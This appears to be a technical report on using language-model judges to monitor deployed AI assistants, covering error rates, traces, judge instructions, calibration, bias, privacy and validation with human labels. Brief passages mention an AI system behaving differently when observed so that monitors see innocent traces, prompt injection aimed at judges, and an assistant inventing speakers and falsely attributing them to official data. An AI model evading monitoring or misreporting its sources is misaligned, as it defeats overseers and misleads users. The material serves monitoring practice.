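# Language-model judges for monitoring deployed AI systems and assessing their risk

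## Judges, monitoring and the measures of error

Companies and public bodies now use AI systems built on large language models (LLMs) to answer customers, search records and do office work. Such a system can produce far more text in a day than its owners could read, so many owners have a second language model read what the system does and report failures. Engineers call this second model a judge. It is instructed to assess another AI system's inputs, outputs or actions against stated criteria. The deployed system it assesses is called the monitored system. This is often an agent, a system whose language model can use tools, such as a database search or a payment function, to work through a task in several steps.

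A hypothetical company's customer-service assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day. About 1,000 of them (1%) contain an ordinary failure, such as stating the wrong refund rule, and about 20 contain a severe one, such as disclosing another customer's data. The company wants to know how often each kind of failure happens, in which conversations, and whether the assistant's performance is getting worse.

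### Why a failing system can look healthy

Suppose a customer asks the assistant how long she has to return a coat, and it tells her 30 days when the company allows 14. Operators of ordinary software watch speed, cost and errors, and all three look fine here, because the reply went out within two seconds at the usual cost and no program reported an error.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*, a June 2026 survey of 157 enterprises, distinguishes monitoring whether an agent is functioning from monitoring whether its answers are right. At 51% of the enterprises, live monitoring covered only whether the agent was functioning. Another 23% had automated checks on the content of answers as they went out. The rest reviewed answers ad hoc or did not know.

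Monitoring is the repeated measurement of a system in use to find failures and changes, while observability is the recording of enough detail about the system's operation to work out afterwards what it did and why. The basic unit of observability is the trace, an ordered record of the messages, model calls, tool calls and their results in one interaction. A company can store a complete trace of every conversation and still not know how many customers were given the wrong refund rule, because nobody has read the traces.

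Companies seem to record what their agents do much more often than they review it. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey from late 2025, found that 89% of respondents had some form of observability for their agents and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls, but only 37% evaluated live behaviour. In Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), 52% of the engineers and technical leads who build agents said they discover problems through customer complaints. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals, in which 85% thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, but 58% said they could reliably catch it. LangChain, Monte Carlo and Splunk all sell observability tools, so each has a commercial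 interest in reporting such gaps.

A judge assesses the content of a trace. Given the conversation about the coat and the company's refund policy, it can compare the two and return a flag, its verdict that the trace contains the failure it was told to look for. Some failures can be detected without a language model. A few lines of code can check whether a refund exceeds a limit, with little computation and the same result every time. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, recommends code for such deterministic failures and a judge for subjective cases, such as whether a reply dodged the customer's question.

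A judge's verdict is limited by the evidence it has. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that an ordinary judge scores a fixed set of material and cannot look up a decisive fact that is missing. For example, a judge that isn't given the refund policy has to guess its terms. Researchers have begun to build agentic judges that run their own checks before giving a verdict. Both kinds of judge still make mistakes, including systematic biases, and the effect of those mistakes depends largely on how the organisation uses the verdict.

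### Four uses of a judge

*Testing before release.* Developers run the assistant on a prepared set of cases and score the results. hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025), a guide for engineers, describes these sets as small, often about a hundred examples, chosen to cover core features, past bugs and known edge cases. Developers rerun the tests with each change to the software, so cost matters, and the guide recommends code checks over judges where code will do. But customers ask things that nobody thought to put in the set. Half of the organisations in the VentureBeat survey had, within the previous year, released an agent or other AI feature that passed their internal evaluations and then failed in front of a customer.

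A judge that scores live traffic after the response receives finished traces, usually a sample of them. It can be slow because the customer already has her answer. Live conversations rarely come with a reference answer that code could compare with the reply, and hamel.dev gives this as the reason teams rely more on judges in production than in testing. When live scoring reveals a new kind of failure, the team adds examples of it to the test set.

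*Blocking a response before delivery.* The judge checks each reply before the customer sees it, and a flag stops the reply. This is the only use in which the judge can prevent the harm from a bad reply. It is also the most demanding, because the judge has to read every reply instead of a sample, a wrong flag withholds a good answer, and the check adds delay. The delay matters more in a live chat than in an overnight batch job. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 66% of the deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and that only 5 of the 20 systems it studied closely needed to respond in real time.

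*Summarising results for a risk assessment.* Managers deciding whether to extend the assistant to a new country need its failure rate over some period, with a realistic margin of error, and have little use for the verdict on any single conversation. To estimate that rate, the company has to know how often the judge flags conversations wrongly and how often it misses failures. If the judge flags 3% of conversations, the share that failed may be higher or lower. A judge that catches many failures but also raises many wrong flags may still be useful for blocking, but its raw count of flags would badly mislead a risk committee.

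### The six categories of NIST AI 800-4

Refund rules and data leaks are only part of what an organisation might want to monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, divides monitoring into six categories. It defines monitoring more loosely than above, as any type of measurement of a system in at least partial operation. It does not specify which of the six a judge can serve, but a rough test is whether the evidence of a failure appears in the trace.

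| Category and its question | What a judge could assess for the customer-service assistant | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended? | Whether replies follow the refund policy and resolve the request | Whether the refund reached the customer's account |
| Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Very little | Uptime, speed, cost and error logs |
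| Human factors: is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Clarity, tone, whether the assistant said that it is an AI system | What customers understood and felt: interviews, surveys, usage data |
| Security: is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Visible attempts at manipulation, personal data in a reply | Access logs, deliberate attack tests, investigation of incidents |
| Compliance: does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether required notices appear, whether users break the terms of service | Legal interpretation, data-retention records, documentation |
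| Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing? | At most, the topics and kinds of advice that recur | Field studies and data on whole populations |

Judges are best suited to monitoring functionality, though even there Rao and colleagues list the lack of high-quality reference answers and the difficulty of detecting gradual decline among the barriers. Operational monitoring hardly needs a judge, because instruments measure speed and uptime directly. A judge can handle part of security monitoring. The only barrier that Rao and colleagues record as specific to security is deceptive behaviour. If a system acts differently when it is observed, the traces that the judge reads may look innocent. Large-scale impacts are the hardest for a judge to detect. Rao and colleagues cite a question from earlier work on incident reporting about how reporting systems could capture a harm that spreads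 across thousands of people and may not be observable in any one of them. A judge that reads conversations one at a time has the same problem.

The six categories are a good guide to what worried people in the field in the first half of 2025. They come from what practitioners said and wrote, not from measurements of how well monitoring works. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted an initial set from 23 papers, partly by having three language models propose groupings based on the abstracts. They then held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025. The reported total attendance is over 250, although the figures for the separate workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into themes, and the literature review grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025.

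One of those worries is about judges. A participant brought up having people annotate a system's outputs and asked, "how does that interact with model as a judge?" Rao and colleagues list the remark under the difficulty of keeping up human review while a system gains users quickly, but they don't answer it. Their open questions include the broader one of how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people have validated. Answering either question has to start with how often the judge and the human annotators are wrong.

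### Counting a judge's errors

An organisation measures a judge by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels, which are trained reviewers' verdicts on the same traces. The labels serve as the standard, even though reviewers also make mistakes. Each trace falls into one of four cells, depending on the judge's verdict and the human label. The illustrative numbers below cover one day at the invented company, where the judge looks for ordinary failures. They assume that the true state of every conversation is known.

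| | Contains the failure | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | 800 | 1,980 |
| **Judge leaves it unflagged** | 200 | 97,020 |

The failure rate is the share of all interactions that truly contain the failure. In this example it is (800 + 200) / 100,000, or 1%.

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of true failures that the judge flags. Here it is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. The judge misses the other 200 failures.

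Specificity is the share of acceptable interactions that the judge leaves unflagged: 97,020 / 99,000, or 98%.

Precision is the share of flags that are true failures, which here is 800 / 2,780, or about 29%. For staff reviewing the flags, it is the probability that the next one is real. About seven in ten flags are false alarms despite the high specificity, because acceptable conversations outnumber failures by 99 to 1.

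The flag rate is the share of judged interactions that the judge flags, rightly or wrongly. In this illustration it is 2,780 / 100,000, or 2.78%, which is nearly three times the failure rate. The company sees the flag rate on its dashboard every day, but it cannot see the failure rate, which is the number it wants.

Some studies instead report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. Accuracy is close to useless when failures are rare. The judge in the illustration has an accuracy of 97.8%, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 99%.

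Each of these measures applies to only one kind of failure. A judge that catches 80% of wrong refund rules may catch a larger or smaller share of data disclosures, so the company would have to measure that share separately. As an illustration, if the judge also caught 80% of the disclosures, it would miss 4 of the 20 severe failures each day.

### How many organisations use judges, and how many also rely on people

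Pan and colleagues offer the most carefully documented figures. They interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey of people who build agents. Of the 306 valid responses, they kept the 86 about systems in production or in a pilot phase. When asked how they evaluate those systems, 52% of respondents said they use an LLM judge, 74% said they have people check the outputs, and 39% said they do both.

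All questions were optional, and only 31 respondents answered this one, so 52% means 16 people and 39% means 12. They were not a random sample, because the researchers recruited through Berkeley events and an online course, a practitioners' meetup and their own professional networks. Even with a random sample of that size, a 95% confidence interval around the 52% would run from about 35% to 68%. The answers date from July to October 2025, and the question covered evaluation both before and after release. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of prevalence.

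LangChain got similar proportions a few weeks later from a larger group of 1,340 respondents, with 53% using judges and 60% using human review. These percentages apparently count only respondents whose organisations run evaluations. The sample leans heavily towards technology companies (63%) and small firms (49% had fewer than 100 people). It is mildly reassuring that two surveys with different biases both put judge use at roughly half.

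The share of organisations in which a judge reads live traffic is probably lower than either figure. Among LangChain's respondents with agents in production, 45% evaluated live behaviour by any method. VentureBeat's more recent figure of 23% covers only automated checks in real time. It excludes teams that score a sample overnight, and some of the checks it includes may be plain code rather than judges. VentureBeat's sample was self-selected and tilted towards mid-sized companies. Only 5% of its respondents fully trusted automated evaluation. When asked which investment in this area would grow most over the next year, 26% chose human review and 16% chose automated evaluation.

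Many teams have settled the question from the NIST workshop by using both judges and human review. In the case studies of Pan and colleagues, every team that used a judge paired it with human review. The judge attached a confidence score to each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random portion of the high-confidence ones. They needed the random portion because a judge can be confidently wrong, and a reviewer who sees only low-confidence cases would miss those errors.

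Whether the pairing beats either party alone is harder to say. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared the three arrangements on live business agents, using independently reviewed human labels as the standard. The task was to decide whether the agent had completed what the user wanted, so precision and recall here concern completed tasks instead of failures. For one agent the results were:

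| Who reviewed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| Human only | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% |
| Judge and human together | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% |

The judge missed nearly half of the completed tasks. The human reviewers recognised more of them but also passed many tasks the agent had not completed, and were less accurate overall than the judge. Together they did better on all three measures, as one would expect if they tend to make different mistakes. But the comparison was observational and had no confidence intervals or significance tests, so the advantage of combining them could be partly luck.

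## What the judge sees and how it reaches a verdict

Before a judge can flag the conversation about the coat, software has to record the conversation, select the parts the judge needs and put them in a prompt. It then has to convert the model's reply into a verdict. Evidence can be lost at any of these steps, and the judge may well return a verdict anyway.

### The trace

An invented trace of the conversation could look like this:

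| Step | Operation | What the trace records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | The customer's question goes in, and a request to look up her order comes out |
| 2 | Tool call: order lookup | A wool coat, delivered 20 days ago |
| 3 | Model call | A request to search the help pages for "returns" |
| 4 | Tool call: help-page search | The general returns page, which allows 30 days, but not the page on coats |
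| 5 | Model call | The reply that she has 30 days |

The assistant accurately repeated what the search returned. The mistake happened in step 4, where the search missed the page on coats, which gives the 14-day limit. A judge that has this trace but not the refund policy would find that the reply matches its source and would probably not flag it.

Engineers call each recorded operation a span. Spans nest inside one another, so a trace is shaped like a tree. *AI agent observability*, a guide from Sentry, which sells monitoring software, gives the example of a request to a chat server. The request contains one agent's run, which contains several model and tool calls and a handover to a second agent that makes its own calls. In another request the guide describes, the model chose the wrong tool in the third of five model calls, the tool returned outdated information, and the model summarised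 that information accurately.

A judge set up for one recording tool would not work with another if each tool named its fields differently. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for these records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to operations such as running an agent, calling a model and executing a tool. It also specifies what the record of each operation, called a span, may include, such as the agent's version, the model requested, the model that responded, the amount of text in the input and output, and an identifier for the conversation.

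OpenTelemetry's conventions make it optional to record the text of messages, the system's standing instructions and the definitions of its tools. OpenTelemetry warns that the message fields are likely to contain personal data. An operator who follows the conventions and doesn't opt in will have records of times, model names and text volumes, but no text for a judge to read.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), writing for the vendor TrueFoundry in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them into a separate repository in June 2026, still labels them "Development" and had made no official release from that repository by 21 August. If a field's name changes between versions, the judge could be missing the evidence it held. The current version does include a standard event for storing an evaluator's score and explanation, so a verdict can be stored with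 the trace it concerns.

### Why the answer alone is not enough

Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call your eval can't* (2026) describes an assistant that a Sentry developer built to help people plan their visit to a conference. It ran on a cheap open model for anonymous visitors. When the developer asked who the famous speakers were, the assistant called a tool that returned each conference track's identifier, name, colour and one-line description, but no speakers. The assistant replied that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage, along with a nonexistent founder of Stability AI. When asked how it knew about Altman, it said it had taken his name from the official conference data.

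A judge that saw only the answer could not have told these names from real ones. Showing it the list of tools used as well might have misled it further, because a tool did run, which made the answer look based on data. The decisive evidence was the tool's output, where the developer found the error by opening the tool call and seeing tracks instead of speakers.

The developer could catch this failure without a language-model judge, because a few lines of code can check that every person named in an answer appears in the tool's output or the speaker database. But the developer wrote that check only after seeing the failure, and remarks that nobody thinks of such a rule on the first day. A judge with a broader instruction, such as to flag any factual claim that the tool outputs don't support, is more likely to catch a fabrication nobody foresaw, provided it receives those outputs.

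### One step, a whole trace or a session

The operator also chooses how much of the record the judge sees. Langfuse, another maker of observability software, lets a judge assess either a single operation or a whole trace, according to its *LLM-as-a-Judge* documentation. A judge assessing a single operation sees only that operation, not the ones before, after or inside it.

Judging one step is quick and makes faults easy to locate. In the coat example, a judge of step 4 could assess whether the search results were relevant to a question about a coat. A judge of step 5 that sees only the reply and the page it was based on would miss the error. Judging the whole trace is better for catching failures that depend on several steps, such as promising a refund without having looked up the order. It takes longer, and Langfuse runs the judge only once the trace has stopped receiving new operations,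 which is too late to block a reply.

Even a whole-trace judge may not read the whole trace. When an agent has several threads of work, Langfuse passes the judge the first one by default. In the documentation's example of a travel planner, the first thread is a preliminary check on the customer's request, and the second contains the plan. An operator who kept the default would collect verdicts on the check and could easily mistake them for verdicts on the plan.

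Some failures only appear across a session, a series of linked interactions with the same customer. Suppose the assistant tells a customer on Monday that her refund is on its way, then opens a new request on Thursday when she asks where it is. Each conversation looks fine by itself. To see that nobody has paid her, the judge must read both, which requires the recording software to have stored a common identifier for them. Tools also differ in what they count as one trace. In Sentry's example, a trace covers a single request to the server, so a customer who sends six messages would produce six traces.

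### The instruction

A judge's instruction contains the criterion, the customer's input, the response and, where one exists, a reference to compare the response with. Here is an illustrative instruction for the refund example:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Decide whether the assistant told the customer a return period that contradicts the refund policy. Assess nothing else, including tone and length. |
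| Evidence | Use the refund policy in force on the day of the conversation, the customer's order record and the full trace, which follow below. Do not rely on what you know about other shops. |
| Permitted verdicts | FLAG: the stated period contradicts the policy. NO FLAG: the stated period matches the policy, or the assistant stated none. CANNOT TELL: the evidence does not settle which period applies. |
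| Output format | Three lines: the assistant's exact words about the return period; the sentence of the policy that applies; the verdict. |

The criterion names one failure because a judge asked whether the reply was "good" might weigh politeness against accuracy in a way that nobody can reconstruct later. The date matters because the company may change its policy, and a judge with the new version would flag old conversations that were correct at the time. The third verdict lets the judge avoid guessing when the policy is missing. The company should count those cases separately, since treating them as passes would hide the conversations with the worst records.

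The order of the output also matters, because a language model writes its reply piece by piece and each piece depends on the text before it. If the verdict came first, any quotations that followed could not affect it and might only justify it. With the quotations first, the judge writes its verdict after copying out the two sentences it must compare, and a human reviewer can check them in seconds.

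A program then reads the last line and stores the verdict, but this can fail. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a judge with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size) on financial advertisements. For 7 to 16% of the original test scenarios, the program could not read the judge's output. Sarkar left those scenarios out of the scores, but an operator of live monitoring has to decide how to handle unreadable replies. Software that records them as "no flag" would lower the judge's sensitivity without anyone noticing.

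### Checklists, numerical scores and rules in code

Under the instruction above, the judge returns a category. It could instead be told to return a number, say from 1 to 10 for how well the reply follows the policy, or to answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

A numerical score suits qualities that come in degrees, such as helpfulness. To find failures, the company has to choose a cut-off that turns scores into verdicts, because sensitivity and specificity are defined for verdicts. Nobody can say in advance whether a 6 means that a customer received the wrong refund rule. Yes-or-no questions avoid the cut-off and also show where a judge and a human reviewer disagree. In the refund example, the questions might be whether the assistant stated a return period, whether it identified the type of item, and whether the period matches the policy for that type.

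However, a checklist can miss a misleading overall impression. Sarkar points out that an advertisement can include every required disclaimer and still mislead. Similarly, a customer can leave a conversation with the wrong idea about refunds even if every sentence about them was accurate.

A rule in code could extract the number of days from the reply about the coat and compare it with the policy. It would fail if the assistant wrote "about a month", or gave the right number for the wrong item. Simple rules do badly on criteria that require interpretation. Sarkar tested a keyword counter on two principles from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The first requires financial promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the second requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The keyword counter was right 52% of the time on the first and 54% on the second, close to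 chance. The 120-billion-parameter judge was right 96% and 74% of the time.

### GovLLM: four small judges and the order of the questions

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, examines how much the form of a checklist can matter. Dussert built GovLLM, an open-source system in which judges continuously score an AI system's responses against regulatory criteria, and tested four small models as judges, all of which can run on a laptop.

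The test set has 49 prompt-response pairs. Transparency, human oversight, data privacy and manipulation of the user have ten pairs each, and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a system's input) has nine. For each pair, each judge answered four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response acknowledges its limitations. Dussert compared the answers with annotations based on regulators' published guidance, but experts had not yet validated these annotations. Each judge went through the set three times, with the four questions in their original order, in reverse, and shuffled. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the annotations.

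| Judge | Parameters | Original order | Reversed | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 3.8 billion | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| gemma3:4b | 4 billion | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 1.7 billion | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| mistral:7b | 7 billion | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

The largest of the four judges was hardly better than chance, since a coin toss would agree with about half of the annotations. It was also the only one that the order of the questions did not affect, but that is weak evidence that it judges well, because a judge that answered "compliant" to everything would not be affected either.

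Reordering the questions tests for position bias, the tendency of a judge's verdict to depend on where something appears. Over the whole set, the largest loss was 11.2 percentage points, for phi4-mini with shuffled questions. The 25-point losses the preprint highlights are on single criteria. Phi4-mini fell from 77.5% to 52.5% on data privacy, and gemma3:4b fell from 80% to 55% on transparency. But gemma3:4b gained 13.6 points on data privacy from the same shuffle.

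Each of these figures rests on about ten cases. Dussert estimates that the margin of error for a single criterion would be about 15 points either way if the four answers on each case were independent, but is closer to 30 because they are not. The study is good evidence that small judges can be sensitive to a change that should make no difference, but it is too small to show how large the effect is.

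Some judges in the study gave a reason that correctly identified a violation and then marked the response as compliant. On a separate set of prompts, mistral:7b, the judge that performed at the level of a coin toss, gave reasons that supported its own scores 92.7% of the time. A well-argued explanation is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right.

Stronger judges do better, though not uniformly. Sarkar's 120-billion-parameter judge reached 96% on one principle but only 74% on the other, with a 95% confidence interval from 62% to 87%. In the business-agent study described earlier, a judge was 75.6% accurate. *DA-RAC* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which is no longer that company's strongest model, to choose the better of two answers, and the model agreed with the human preference 72.7% of the time. The tasks differ too much to rank the judges, but the 22-point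 gap between Sarkar's two principles, with the same judge, suggests that the criterion can matter as much as the model.

Sarkar's figures also need caution. The judge model also wrote the test scenarios, to match a target verdict, and Sarkar was the only labeller. A second judge from a different model family, given the same scenarios, agreed well with the first on the easier principle (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect) but only moderately on the harder one (0.49).

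Adding worked examples to the instruction sometimes helps. In GovLLM, five annotated examples per criterion raised the agreement of three judges by 5 to 12 points. The overall agreement of qwen3:1.7b stayed about the same, although it rose 43.7 points on prompt injection and fell 30 on human oversight. When Wu and colleagues selected examples for each case by similarity, GPT-5.1's score rose from 72.7% to 84.7%. With randomly chosen examples, a smaller judge's score fell from 70% to 52%. Their comparison used only 50 cases, and the correct answer had the same label in all of them, so a program that always gave that label would have scored 100%. It is still plausible that irrelevant examples can do harm. For instance, an example in which customers may return shoes for 30 days could mislead a judge deciding a case about coats.

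### One judge or a panel

If judges make different mistakes, several together should do better than one. Dussert cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models from different families matched human judgements more closely than a single large judge did, at about a seventh of the cost.

GovLLM's panel does not test this. It assigns each criterion to the judge with the best record on it: phi4-mini handles data privacy, manipulation and prompt injection, and qwen3:1.7b handles transparency and human oversight. This scored 72.6%, against 69.1% for phi4-mini alone. But Dussert chose the assignments and scored them on the same 49 cases, and a fair test would use new ones. Picking the best judge for each criterion after seeing the results will nearly always produce a gain, even if the judges differ only by luck. A second arrangement, which averaged all four judges,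 scored 61.8%, practically the same as the mean of their separate scores, though a majority vote could have scored differently.

A panel also takes more compute, because every member has to read the trace. How much it helps depends on how independent the members' errors are, and models that learned from similar data may share blind spots with one another and with the monitored system. A panel's disagreements may be its most useful output. On one response, phi4-mini gave a score of 0 and qwen3:1.7b gave a 1. Dussert proposes sending such cases to a person instead of averaging the scores.

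### What a judge's confidence is worth

A judge can also report its confidence in a verdict, such as 90%. This number is useful only if the judge is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A judge can be accurate without being well calibrated, and vice versa.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the verdicts into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bands:

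ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in band b − average confidence in band b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in band b and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 verdicts with 70% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, which means the judge's stated confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points.

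Sarkar's judge gave each advertisement a probability of complying with the principle. These probabilities bunched near the extremes, and their raw calibration error was 0.22 to 0.27. A compliance officer who read "95% likely to comply" as a real probability would have been seriously misled.

Sarkar corrected the judge with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve to a small set of labelled cases. If r is the raw confidence, the corrected confidence is

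s = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·r + b))

where a and b are the two numbers that best fit the labelled cases. As an illustration, with a = 4 and b = −2.5, a raw confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.79. As long as a is positive, the cases keep their order and only the numbers attached to them change. With 20 labelled scenarios for fitting, the error on the remaining scenarios fell to 0.04 for one principle and 0.10 for the other. Those are encouraging results from very few labels, but only about 40 scenarios per principle remained for the test, so the exact values could easily shift in a larger sample.

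### Length and other biases

A judge can be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated on particular groups of cases. Suppose the customer-service judge gives 1,000 verdicts with 90% confidence, half on short conversations and half on long ones. If it is right 98% of the time on the short ones and 82% on the long ones, its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence exactly. But anyone who relied on that confidence for long conversations would trust the judge too much.

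*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) uses this idea to measure and correct several biases at once in judges that choose between two answers to the same prompt. Length bias here is a systematic gap between the judge's confidence and people's preferences when one answer is longer than the other. Position bias is a similar gap that depends on which answer comes first, and family bias is one that depends on whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family.

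The correction, called CaLLM, adjusts the judge's confidence after the judge has given it. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, then takes the difference between the two lists. A second program learns from comparisons people have already labelled for which kinds of difference the judge tends to be too confident or not confident enough, and adjusts the confidence to compensate. It does not require information about length in advance, although adding the length comparison as an input helps.

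The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta as the judge and five public datasets, the largest with 73,900 comparisons. On that dataset, the calibration error for length was 19.2 with the best competing correction and 5.6 with CaLLM, where 0 is perfect. Across the datasets, CaLLM reduced the uncorrected judge's calibration error by a median of about 60% for length, 64% for position and 46% for family. No other method's reduction for length exceeded 22%. The judge's accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and from 63% to 69% on the largest dataset.

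So length bias was large in at least one big dataset, and the methods designed before CaLLM removed only a modest part of it. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to monitoring. A judge that reads a single trace has no second answer to compare it with, and the paper leaves such verdicts to future work. A long conversation also gives an assistant more chances to make a mistake, so a higher flag rate on long conversations would not by itself be evidence of bias. To check for bias, the company would have to compare the judge's errors on short and long traces that people have labelled. The correction also becomes less reliable for rare groups, and data disclosures are very rare in the running example, at 20 a day.

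The text under assessment can itself influence the judge that reads it, so verdicts on text from untrusted sources deserve extra caution.

### The privacy cost of reading conversations

Everything above depends on the judge being allowed to read what customers wrote. People tell a customer-service assistant their addresses, their illnesses and why they need a refund, and most of them probably don't expect anyone else to read it.

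Judging adds copies of this material. The operator first has to turn on the recording of message text, which the OpenTelemetry conventions leave off by default. If the judge runs on another company's servers, the conversation goes there too. The judge's run also leaves a record. Langfuse, for example, creates a full trace of every evaluation, including the instruction with the customer's text filled in, so that engineers can investigate errors. As Wang notes, the recording standard does not specify how long to keep such data, where to store it or who may look at it, so the operator has to decide.

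One response is to run the judge in-house. Dussert tested small models for this reason, and argues that sending conversations to an outside provider for a compliance check can itself conflict with European data-protection law, which restricts transfers of personal data abroad. The scores in the GovLLM table suggest what an operator may lose by doing this, at least with models small enough for a laptop.

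Removing personal details before judging is another option. It works well for the refund rule, since the judge doesn't need the customer's name to compare 30 days with 14. But it can remove the evidence of a data disclosure, because the judge needs evidence that an address belongs to another customer to recognise that the assistant shouldn't have revealed it. Consistent placeholders, such as "customer A" and "customer B", would preserve the distinction between customers if the software that inserts them made no mistakes.

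Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system that reports on groups of conversations instead of individual ones. A language model summarises each conversation and is instructed to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them. The analyst can then learn, without reading any messages, that many people ask for help with a certain kind of task.

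A model still reads the conversations, so Clio mainly limits what people see. For the invented company, a Clio report could show that complaints about coat returns had become common, which might lead someone to find the faulty search. It would not give a verdict on the customer's conversation or a measured failure rate. The rule that protects privacy by dropping small groups could also drop the 20 conversations a day in which the assistant disclosed someone's data.

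## Checking the judge against human labels

The judges described so far gave the right verdict between half and 96% of the time, depending on the model and the criterion. A company can't tell from these figures how accurate its own judge is for its customers and refund policy, so it has to compare the judge's verdicts with those of trained people who read some of the same conversations.

### A validation study, step by step

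The reviewers need a written definition of the failure that matches the criterion in the judge's instruction. For the refund rule, someone has to decide whether it counts as a failure if the assistant gives the wrong period and corrects itself two messages later. If nobody decides this beforehand, the reviewers and the judge may apply different definitions, and the resulting disagreements will count as the judge's errors.

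The company then has to find enough failures. Since about 1% of conversations contain one, a random sample of 300 would yield about three, too few to estimate what share the judge catches. The company therefore needs failures from elsewhere, such as customer complaints, refund disputes and conversations that staff have written with a planted mistake. None of these is a fair sample, because complaints over-represent mistakes that customers noticed, and planted mistakes are often more obvious than real ones. The judge's own past flags are the worst source for measuring sensitivity, because the judge has already caught every failure among them. The company can get acceptable conversations more easily, from nearly any random sample of live traffic.

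Two reviewers label every case separately. They see the trace and the refund policy, but not the judge's verdict or each other's labels. A reviewer who has just read a fluent explanation of why a reply is fine may well agree with it, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) similarly had three language-technology researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They excluded one researcher under quality rules set in advance, and the remaining two gave the same label to only 266 pairs (66.5%). A single reviewer's labels would not have shown that a third of the pairs were open to dispute.

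When the two reviewers disagree, they can discuss the case while consulting the policy or hand it to a third person. The company should keep both the original labels and the settled ones. If the reviewers disagreed on one refund case in five, the company probably needs to rewrite the definition before concluding that the judge is inaccurate.

Some labelled cases must be kept from the engineers until they have finished tuning the judge. Engineers usually improve a judge by reading its mistakes and rewording its instruction. After ten rounds on the same 100 cases, the judge will do well on those cases partly because the engineers have fitted the wording to them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that evaluation systems with LLM judges rarely separate the cases used to tune a judge from those used to validate it, although machine-learning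 researchers routinely do so for other models. If the judge does badly on the held-out cases and the engineers revise the instruction in response, the next test needs new cases.

Finally, the company runs the judge on the held-out cases and reports its sensitivity and specificity separately, each with an uncertainty interval. A single combined score would hide whether the judge tends to miss failures or raise false alarms.

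### How precise the result is

Suppose the held-out set contains 30 known failures and the judge catches 27. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% exact interval from about 73% to 98%. The judge would catch 27 or more about 2.5% of the time if its true sensitivity were 73%, and 27 or fewer about 2.5% of the time if it were 98%. In the invented company, which has 1,000 ordinary failures a day, the judge could be missing from about 20 to about 270 of them.

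More failures narrow the interval, though slowly:

| Failures caught | Measured sensitivity | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 73% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 88% to 100% |

The last row matters for severe failures. A judge that catches all 30 data disclosures in a validation set may still miss one in ten of the disclosures outside it.

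With so few cases, the method used to calculate the interval also matters. The textbook formula, which assumes a bell curve, gives 79% to 101% for a judge that catches 27 of 30 failures, but the true rate can't exceed 100%. Arawjo considers that formula unrealistic for small test sets and, based on simulations, also warns against bootstrap intervals (which come from repeatedly resampling the data) when there are fewer than 100 cases. Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

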